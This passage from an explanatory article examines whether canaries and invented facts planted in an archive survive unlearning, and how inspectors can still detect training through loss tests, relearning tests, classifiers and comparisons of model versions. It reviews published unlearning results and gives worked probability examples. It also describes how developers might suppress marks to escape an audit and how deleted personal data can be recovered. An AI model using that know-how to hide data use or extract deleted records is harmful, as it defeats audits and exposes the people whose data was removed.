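|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.597 | 0.166 | 0.591 | 0.116 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.596 | 0.477 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BLADE | 0.599 | 0.002 | 0.593 | 0.009 |

BLADE kept utility at the level of a retrained model even with 20 authors removed. This supports the argument that invented facts can be removed without much loss when nothing else depends on them. But BLADE pushed the probability of the right answers far below the retrained model's, so the model still did not treat those answers normally. The researchers also knew exactly which facts to remove. An archive might describe its pie in a thousand documents, which would probably make the pie harder to remove than a TOFU author. Krishnan and colleagues found that frequently repeated facts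 are harder to unlearn.

The material to forget can also be much closer to the material to keep. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured how similar the two were in word use, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.17 when two TOFU authors were to be forgotten and 0.96 in a collection of BBC news articles. On the news articles, BLADE left more of the unwanted knowledge than a retrained model had (0.545 compared with 0.324) and lost some of the knowledge it should have kept (0.490 compared with 0.552). The researchers suspect that the overlap caused this but haven't tested it separately. An invented fact written into an archive's documents in their own style might be closer to the news articles than to TOFU.

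Facts can be connected by implication as well as by similar wording. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details of 100 invented people. Suppose unlearning removes from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but leaves the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone can work out the missing fact from those two and the experiment's family rules. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) likewise warns that a fact missing from a model's direct answers can often be inferred from related facts the model has kept.

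Wu and colleagues unlearned 55 facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact with little loss elsewhere, but also removing the facts that implied it caused much more loss. When a method removed at least 80% of the facts needed to block the inference, the model lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts on average. The best combination of method and model kept 77% of them. Losses were greatest among closely related facts. In the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved over 80% of the biographical details but only about 60% of the family relationships.

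A developer would find Heritage Pie easier to remove, because no real fact implies that the pie comes from Argentina. Other invented details might imply it, such as a remark that Argentines consider the pie a national treat, but the developer could discard those too. If the removal damaged any true knowledge, it would probably be what the model knows about Argentine food.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They chose 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books that the model could infer in the most ways from other facts it knew. For example, it can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because both are Arthur's children. The researchers removed the targets alone, with all the supporting facts they had found, or with a smaller selection of supporting facts meant to break every chain of inference.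 The table shows the results for negative preference optimization, a common unlearning method.

| Facts removed | Qwen: weakening of chains | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: weakening of chains | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 79% | 89% | 57% | 90% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 97% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 93% | 78% | 70% | 90% |

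Wang and colleagues want the chains to break, so they count more weakening as better. A developer who wants to keep the surrounding knowledge would see the weakening in the first row as damage. Removing only the targets from Qwen weakened the chains behind them by 79% on average and changed 11% of its answers about nearby facts. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 81.8% to 81.2%, so that test would not have revealed the damage. The 79% may be somewhat inflated, since a chain that supports one target could run through another. These facts were also about as far from an isolated, invented fact as the researchers could find.

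Weaving a mark into other knowledge might therefore mean that removing the mark damages that knowledge, but weaving it in doesn't reliably make it survive. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) asked four models about Harry Potter and US senators, and scored each question by how well connected its people and things were in the source texts. Before unlearning, the models were better at questions about well-connected material, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which trains the model to give generic replies, weakened this pattern but didn't reverse it. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, the correlation fell to between −0.14 and −0.25, so well-connected material was slightly more likely to be lost.

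Shah and colleagues think this happens because connected facts share weights, so each step against one fact changes weights that the others use, and the damage accumulates. The correlation is weak (even −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation), and the experiments don't measure the shared weights directly.

### A hundred marks

An archive can plant many inventions in the hope that at least one survives. Suppose a developer's edit suppresses each of 100 marks with probability 0.95, and the outcomes are independent. The probability that all of them fall silent is

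0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. On average, five survive.

Surviving marks count as evidence only if the inspector uses a strict threshold. With a threshold of −1.7, about 5% of the marks would seem to have survived even in a model that never saw any of them, so that model would pass all 100 tests about as rarely as the treated one. With −4, the chance of any false alarm among 100 marks is only about 0.3%.

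The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, though, because the developer makes one edit to one model. Suppose that nine times out of ten the edit works well and suppresses each mark with probability 0.999. The tenth time it works badly and suppresses each with probability 0.509. Averaged over both cases, each mark still falls silent with probability 0.95. But the chance that all 100 do is now

0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.509¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.81

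or 81% instead of 0.6%. Planting more marks of the same kind gives much less protection when a single edit can weaken all of them.

Such an edit might not need a list of the marks. Curvature editing, for example, weakened memorized passages that nobody had targeted, but it also badly damaged the model's memory of rare facts. If it erased a hundred invented facts, it would probably erase many of the archive's real ones too.

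Even if the developer has a list, removing more facts can be harder. Wang and colleagues removed 50, 100 and 200 facts from Qwen, each time with selected supporting facts. The average weakening of the chains fell from 99% to 92% and then 73%. At 200 facts, the weakening was 84% with gradient ascent and 49% with another method. Part of the decline may have occurred because the search found fewer of the chains behind the added facts. BLADE's results with 20 authors also show that removing more facts doesn't necessarily harm the rest of the model.

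Even if every mark weakens together, the archive still benefits from having drawn the attributes of each invention separately, because an inspector can combine the results without raising the risk of a false accusation. If an edit brought each of 100 marks to a z-score of −0.3, none would stand out, but the combined score would be −0.3 × √100 = −3. To raise the combined score to −1.7, the developer would have to raise the average z-score to −0.17.

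## What suppression leaves behind, and what a silent mark shows

A mark is *silent* when an inspector finds no response to it. The model may never have trained on the marked collection, or it may have trained on it without learning the mark. The developer may also have erased what the model learned about the mark, or trained the model to suppress its response. A loss test gives a z-score near 0 in each of these cases. A suppressed response, unlike an erased one, can come back, and an inspector may be able to restore it deliberately.

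### Hidden and erased knowledge

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this difference inside models. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to an answer:

contribution = activation × (change in the answer's probability per unit of activation)

A neuron with a positive contribution pushes the model toward the answer, and one with a negative contribution pushes it away. Suppose the supporting neurons contribute a total of 5 and the opposing ones −1. Unlearning could cut the supporting total to 1, which would leave little of the knowledge in place. It could instead strengthen the opposition to −5, which would leave the model just as silent but keep the supporting total at 5.

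Yang and colleagues used several common methods to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model unlearn facts about celebrities. In most cases, neurons' contributions against an answer grew much more than the contributions supporting it shrank. They call the neurons that come to oppose an answer "spurious unlearning neurons". The contributions are calculated from gradients, so they only estimate how the model stores a fact.

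The researchers then retrained the unlearned models on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from 0% to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. Training on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts brought accuracy to between 14% and 33%.

The higher figures are hard to explain unless the models still held some of the facts. The lower ones are less convincing, because random guessing seems to score about 33% on this test, and a model that merely changed its guesses would get right some answers it had previously got wrong. The tests may also have been small, since the highest figure, 68.42%, matches 13 correct answers out of 19. Yang and colleagues developed a method that discourages the opposing contributions from growing. With this method, accuracy was only 15% after the same retraining on forgotten facts, so unlearning doesn't have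 to leave facts hidden in the model.

### How a relearning test works

A model that knows a fact after training on it may have already known it or may have just learned it. A *relearning test* therefore has to check whether the model learns the removed information faster or more fully than a model that never had it. One way is to retrain the model on part of the removed material and test it on the rest.

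In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this design, which they took from Deeb and Roger. They split the material 80/20, chosen so that one part reveals as little as possible about the other, and made the model unlearn both. They then retrained it on the larger part and tested it on the smaller one.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 57.6% on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. After unlearning with RMU, a common method that scrambles the model's internal activations on unwanted text, it scored 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining raised its score to 54.6% on questions whose answers it had not been shown again, recovering about 90% of the loss. Xiao and colleagues report that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88%.

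To explain this, they examined the model's activations on the material to be forgotten and ordered the directions in which these varied from most to least variable. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the few most variable directions, which many pieces of text share. Retraining on some of the text therefore reversed the change for the rest as well. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change that retraining reverses in a given direction:

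share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × training steps)

where c is a constant. If the exponent is −3 for a highly variable direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is −0.03 and the same retraining reverses only 3%.

They then built a method that concentrates unlearning in the less variable directions. In its best combination with other techniques, the cybersecurity score was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after retraining, while the score on a general knowledge test fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. The results don't include a model that never had the hazardous knowledge, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining rise is recovery rather than ordinary learning from related text. But they suggest that a developer with a good method could pass a relearning test that most earlier methods fail.

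### Isolated details come back together

A model may be able to work out one part of cybersecurity from another, because the parts are connected. A mark is more like a phone number, which nobody can deduce from other phone numbers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested details of this kind in *PrivUn*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on personal information from the energy company Enron's emails, then made it unlearn a fifth of that information. They asked the model for the details directly, both before and after fine-tuning it on 50 examples.

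| Model | Details given when asked | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the details | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Never trained on them | 0.02% | 13.1% |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | under 0.5% | 54–55% |
| Unlearned with negative preference optimization | 0.5% | 57–58% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0% | 18–20% |

Even the model in the first row, which had never unlearned anything, gave four times as many details after fine-tuning, so the 50 examples mostly taught it how to answer this kind of question. It is therefore more useful to compare the unlearned models with the model in the second row, which never trained on the details. With the same amount of fine-tuning, the model unlearned with negative preference optimization gave more than four times as many details as the second-row model. The gradient ascent and RMU models had more passes through the examples, so those comparisons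 are less exact.

RMU came closest to real removal, but the model's score on questions about news articles fell from 27 to 8. The contrast was also weaker on details about TOFU's invented authors. A model that never trained on those details gave 2% of them after fine-tuning, while the model treated with gradient ascent gave 26% of the details targeted for removal and 9% of the others.

In the Enron experiment, unlearning a fifth of the details silenced the other four fifths just as thoroughly. How far the model forgot a detail was almost unrelated to who had emailed whom. It depended much more on how closely the detail's gradient matched the gradients of the details the researchers had unlearned (correlation 0.73). If planted marks behaved the same way, a developer who found a few of an archive's marks might silence all of them at once, and an inspector might then be able to revive them together.

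### A relearning test for planted marks

The model that had never trained on the Enron details still produced 13% of them after fine-tuning. Many email addresses can be guessed from a person's name, and Llama's original training data may have included some of the emails. To know what recovery rate to expect, an inspector would need a comparison model that had never trained on the data in question, and nobody can supply one for a large commercial model.

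Random strings avoid this problem. Suppose an archive planted 100 independently drawn strings, and a developer has suppressed the signal from all of them. An inspector with a copy of the model retrains it on 50 of the strings, then measures its loss on the other 50 and on a fresh set of control strings. The retraining may teach the model a good deal about what the archive's strings look like, but this helps equally with the held-back strings and the controls, so a model that never trained on the collection would show no systematic difference between them. If the held-back strings have a systematically lower loss than the controls, the model must have held some trace of them before the retraining.

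Even a small difference would be enough. Suppose the retraining lowers the average loss on the controls from 3.0 to 2.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the held-back strings average 2.7. Their average z-score is only about −0.5, which would be weak evidence from a single string, but the combined score for 50 independent strings is −0.5 × √50, or about −3.5.

An archive with only one canary has no others to hold back, but an inspector could measure how quickly the model learns that one. The inspector would teach the canary to one copy of the model and a different control string to each of 99 other copies, with identical training. If the model had never seen the canary, there would be a one-in-a-hundred chance that it learned the canary faster than all 99 controls.

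Nobody seems to have run either test on planted strings. The Enron results make it plausible that the first would work, since those details were also isolated and still returned together. But the details all answered the same kind of question, so the fine-tuning may have undone a general suppression of such answers. Canaries at the ends of unrelated documents might have less in common. If unlearning suppressed each canary by changing a different set of weights, retraining on half of them would do little to restore the others.

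A failure to revive the marks is therefore weak evidence that they were never there. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) review 187 works on keeping information out of models and removing it afterwards. They argue that forgetting should be measured by how easily a model relearns with a little help, not by its current performance. When they tried unlearning methods on an image classifier, most looked successful until they let the model relearn, when it behaved quite differently from a retrained one.

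They offer a formal guarantee only for *certified unlearning*, which requires that the unlearned model be statistically close to a retrained one. For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearning gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in S) + ζ

and the same has to hold with the two sides exchanged. Any test an inspector runs divides models into those that pass and those that fail, so the guarantee covers every test of the finished model, including relearning. With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.001, a test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models would flag at most about 1.2% of certified ones. Here the retrained model would have to be one trained on the same documents without the marks. The common methods in the experiments above, such as gradient ascent and RMU, come with no such guarantee.

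### Signs that someone has unlearned something

Unlearning can also leave detectable traces, whether or not the removed knowledge returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to distinguish four chat models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, from versions that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Guessing would be right half the time. Some classifiers used only the models' answers, while others used the internal activations from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities.

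The classifiers that used activations were nearly perfect. Those that used the models' answers did well on questions about the hazardous topics, where a model treated with RMU often wrote nonsense. On unrelated questions, their accuracy for RMU ranged from 54% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Negative preference optimization was much easier to detect. It changed the models' writing so much that classifiers identified even the smallest one at least 99% of the time.

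An inspector would rarely have such good conditions, because the classifiers learned from examples of the same model before and after unlearning, which a developer accused of hiding something is unlikely to supply. Some classifiers also worked on other models, with accuracies from 75% to 99%, but one trained on Llama was right only 49% to 58% of the time on the other three.

It is also doubtful whether the result extends from unlearning a whole topic to removing a single string. The models had unlearned material covered by 3,668 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, and the methods changed how they processed a wide range of text. Removing one canary could be a far smaller change, with no visible effect on other answers. The classifiers applied to answers also needed suitable training examples. Their accuracy on unrelated questions fell to between 52% and 61% when they were trained only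 on answers to hazardous questions.

An archive has an advantage that these classifiers lack, because it knows exactly which string to examine. A developer who pushes the loss on that string too high leaves a trace there. If removal raised the loss on the canary in the first worked example from 2.0 to 4.0, the result would be

z = (4.0 − 3.0) / 0.2 = +5

which is as far from normal as the original −5. An inspector who wants to catch both kinds of deviation has to allow for two ways of being wrong by chance. To keep false alarms at one in twenty, the threshold moves from −1.7 to about ±2, a small price for the extra coverage.

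This overshooting occurs in practice, as in the experiments where unlearning pushed the probability of invented facts far below that of a retrained model. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to help developers recognize stolen copies of their models. They chose 100 questions that a model answers confidently and trained it against its usual answers, while trying to preserve everything else. The average probability of those answers fell from about 0.66 to about 10⁻¹⁷. If a suspicious model is unexpectedly unable to give the same answers, the owner has evidence that it was copied.

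Before further training, the test recognized the treated model on all 100 questions. The trace faded as the model trained on ordinary conversations:

| Further training steps | Questions showing the trace, using probabilities | Using only the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 23% | 18% |

The trace faded because the old answers became more probable again. If a canary behaved the same way, a developer who raised its loss above the normal range and then kept training could see the loss fall back through that range toward its original level.

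Xu and colleagues could use a fixed threshold because a confident answer should never have a tiny probability, but random strings always do. At a loss of 3.0 per token, an ordinary 20-token string has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, lower than that of a suppressed ForgetMark answer. An inspector can therefore recognize overshooting on a canary only by comparing the canary with control strings.

A score of +5, unlike −5, shows that someone trained the model against that particular string, since nothing else would make one random string less likely than the rest. It doesn't prove that the model was trained on the archive, because a developer who received a list of canaries might suppress them all as a precaution, without checking whether the model had learned any of them.

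### Comparing two versions of a model

If the developer released the model before removing the mark, an inspector can test the old version, so suppressing the mark in the new one achieves nothing. An old version can be useful even when its own response to the mark is too weak to count as evidence.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed how much a comparison can reveal. They trained models on a collection of text and then trained them again without a tenth of it, so the second version of each model never saw the removed text. They then combined the two models' predictions to reconstruct it:

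log(combined score) = log(p after) + w × (log(p before) − log(p after))

where w is greater than 1, so that the formula exaggerates the difference between the models. Suppose the old model gives one possible next word a probability of 0.4 and another 0.3. The new model still gives the first 0.4 but gives the second only 0.1. With w = 2, the score of the first word is 0.4²/0.4 = 0.4 and that of the second is 0.3²/0.1 = 0.9. The old model alone would have chosen the first word. The comparison picks out the second because it lost probability when the text was gone.

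The researchers supplied the first half of each removed text from the MUSE benchmark and counted how often they recovered the second half in full:

| Source of the reconstruction | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

The new models retained almost none of the text, so the removal had worked. The extra information came from the difference between the old and new models. The method helped most when the old model had memorized the text moderately well, and its advantage shrank with more training.

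An inspector who already knows the mark doesn't have to reconstruct anything. In a hypothetical example, the loss on a canary was 2.76 in the old version of the model, for an unremarkable z-score of −1.2, and is exactly 3.0 in the new one. Neither version fails the test. But if the loss on control strings typically changed by only 0.03 between the versions, the canary's rise of 0.24 is eight times the normal change. Comparing each string with itself removes most of the chance variation between strings. Losses would vary more between versions separated by a long period of training.

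Such a change would be good evidence that the old version had learned the canary, even if nobody meant to remove it. Ordinary further training also makes a model forget memorized strings, but it shouldn't raise the loss on a string the model never learned more than on the controls. The inspector may not need the old model. Wu and colleagues point out that someone could save a model's probabilities while a service still provides them. An archive could do this for its marks and a set of controls whenever a company releases a new model.

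### What a developer can prove

The comparison can also serve a developer who wants to demonstrate a deletion. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that a company which has unlearned someone's data should be able to show evidence of it. They measure the average change over the tokens of a text:

gap = average of (log-probability in the original model − log-probability in the unlearned model)

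The gap is the rise in loss. If the loss on a canary goes from 2.0 to 3.0, the gap is 1.0. The gap should be near zero for text the developer meant to keep. The developer can demonstrate deletion if the gap distinguishes the deleted texts from the retained ones.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: whether the gap provides this evidence, whether the model forgot what it should, whether it kept the rest, and whether an outsider could tell from its answers which data it had unlearned. No method met all four. A large gap makes the evidence clear but also tends to make the model behave oddly on the deleted text, which outsiders can notice.

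Their solution first widens the gap where it is too small, with a target of 6. For the canary, that would raise the loss from 2.0 to 8.0 and give a z-score of +25. This change proves the deletion to an auditor, but it would also be obvious to an inspector with access to the new model's probabilities. The second step hides the change from users by having the original model draft each answer and rejecting drafts in which the gap points to deleted material.

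The original model, which was trained on the deleted text, therefore stays in use behind a filter. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtained the weights of either model might be able to extract the deleted data, and warn against using the method for openly released models. The filter also blocked legitimate answers when deleted and retained texts resembled each other. On a collection of news articles, the average score for retained material fell from 0.569 to 0.380. An archive's marks could resemble its contents in the same way.

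This kind of audit can show that a developer has changed how a model treats certain texts, but not that the new model resembles one that never trained on them. It also assumes the developer admits to training on the data. A developer who denies using an archive has no earlier, marked version of the model to offer for comparison, and the lack of one doesn't show whether the archive was used.

### What each test requires

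Most of these tests need more access than a commercial service gives its users:

| Test | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Recitation, questions about an invented fact, or counts of biased wording | Text answers, in large numbers for biased wording |
| Loss compared with controls, in either direction | Probabilities for text the inspector supplies |
| Relearning | The weights, or a fine-tuning service and a way to test the result |
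| Classifier for unlearned models | Answers or internal activations, and examples from similar models before and after unlearning |
| Comparison of two versions | Probabilities from both, possibly saved earlier |
| Proof of deletion | Both models, which usually only the developer has |

A developer who offers only text answers rules out most of the tests in the table. Recitation is then the main test left for a canary, and Obliviate has shown that a developer can make models pass it. A fine-tuning service allows more tests. Its drawback for the archive is that the developer receives the training files, so an inspector who uploads 50 secret strings discloses them. Running the test on downloaded weights, or on a court-supervised copy, would avoid this.

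Signs of unlearning can also have innocent explanations. Developers unlearn personal information because the law may require it, books and articles because of copyright, and hazardous knowledge for safety. The classifiers that detected unlearned models would flag all of these cases. To support an accusation, a trace has to be specific to the mark, and even then the developer may have removed the archive's documents at the archive's request. Publishing old and new versions of a model for inspection could also expose the people whose data the developer had deleted. Wu and colleagues used their comparison to recover details from simulated medical records that a model had supposedly forgotten.

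### How much a silent mark is worth

Suppose an inspector considers it equally likely before testing that a developer did or didn't train on an archive. The mark is silent in 99% of models that never trained on it. It is also silent in 2% of models that did, because some fail to learn it. If the mark turns out to be silent, the probability that the developer trained on the archive is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99) ≈ 2%

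and the developer is almost certainly innocent. This assumes that nobody suppresses marks. If 40% of the developers who train on the archive do so successfully, the mark is silent in those 40% and in 2% of the remaining 60%:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.412

The probability that the developer trained on the archive is then

0.412 / (0.412 + 0.99) ≈ 29%

The same result from the same test has become much weaker evidence of innocence, only because suppression has become more common.

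| Share of violators who suppress the mark | Probability of training, given a silent mark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the inspector learns nothing from a silent mark, since the probability is the same as before the test. Nobody knows the true share, which would vary with the developer and the test. For example, a developer who can suppress recitation but not the loss response may or may not belong in the 40%, depending on which of the two the inspector tests.

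The inspector's starting estimate also matters. If the inspector had put the chance that the developer used the archive at only 10%, a silent mark would lower that estimate to 0.2% without suppression and to about 4% with suppression.

A second test can recover some of the lost evidence. Suppose a relearning test revives 70% of suppressed marks, gives a false alarm in 1% of models that never trained on the archive, and finds nothing in models that trained on it but never learned the mark. With even starting odds and 40% suppression, a silent mark leaves a 29% probability that the model trained on the archive. That probability falls to about 12% if the test fails to revive the mark and rises to about 97% if it succeeds. The 70% is invented, because nobody has measured how well the test works on planted marks.

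Suppression only slightly weakens a positive response as evidence. Such a response raises the probability that the developer trained on the archive to 99.0% without suppression and 98.3% with 40% suppression. The second figure is lower because fewer violators produce one. The rate of false accusations doesn't change, because it depends only on how often a model that never saw the mark responds to it by chance.
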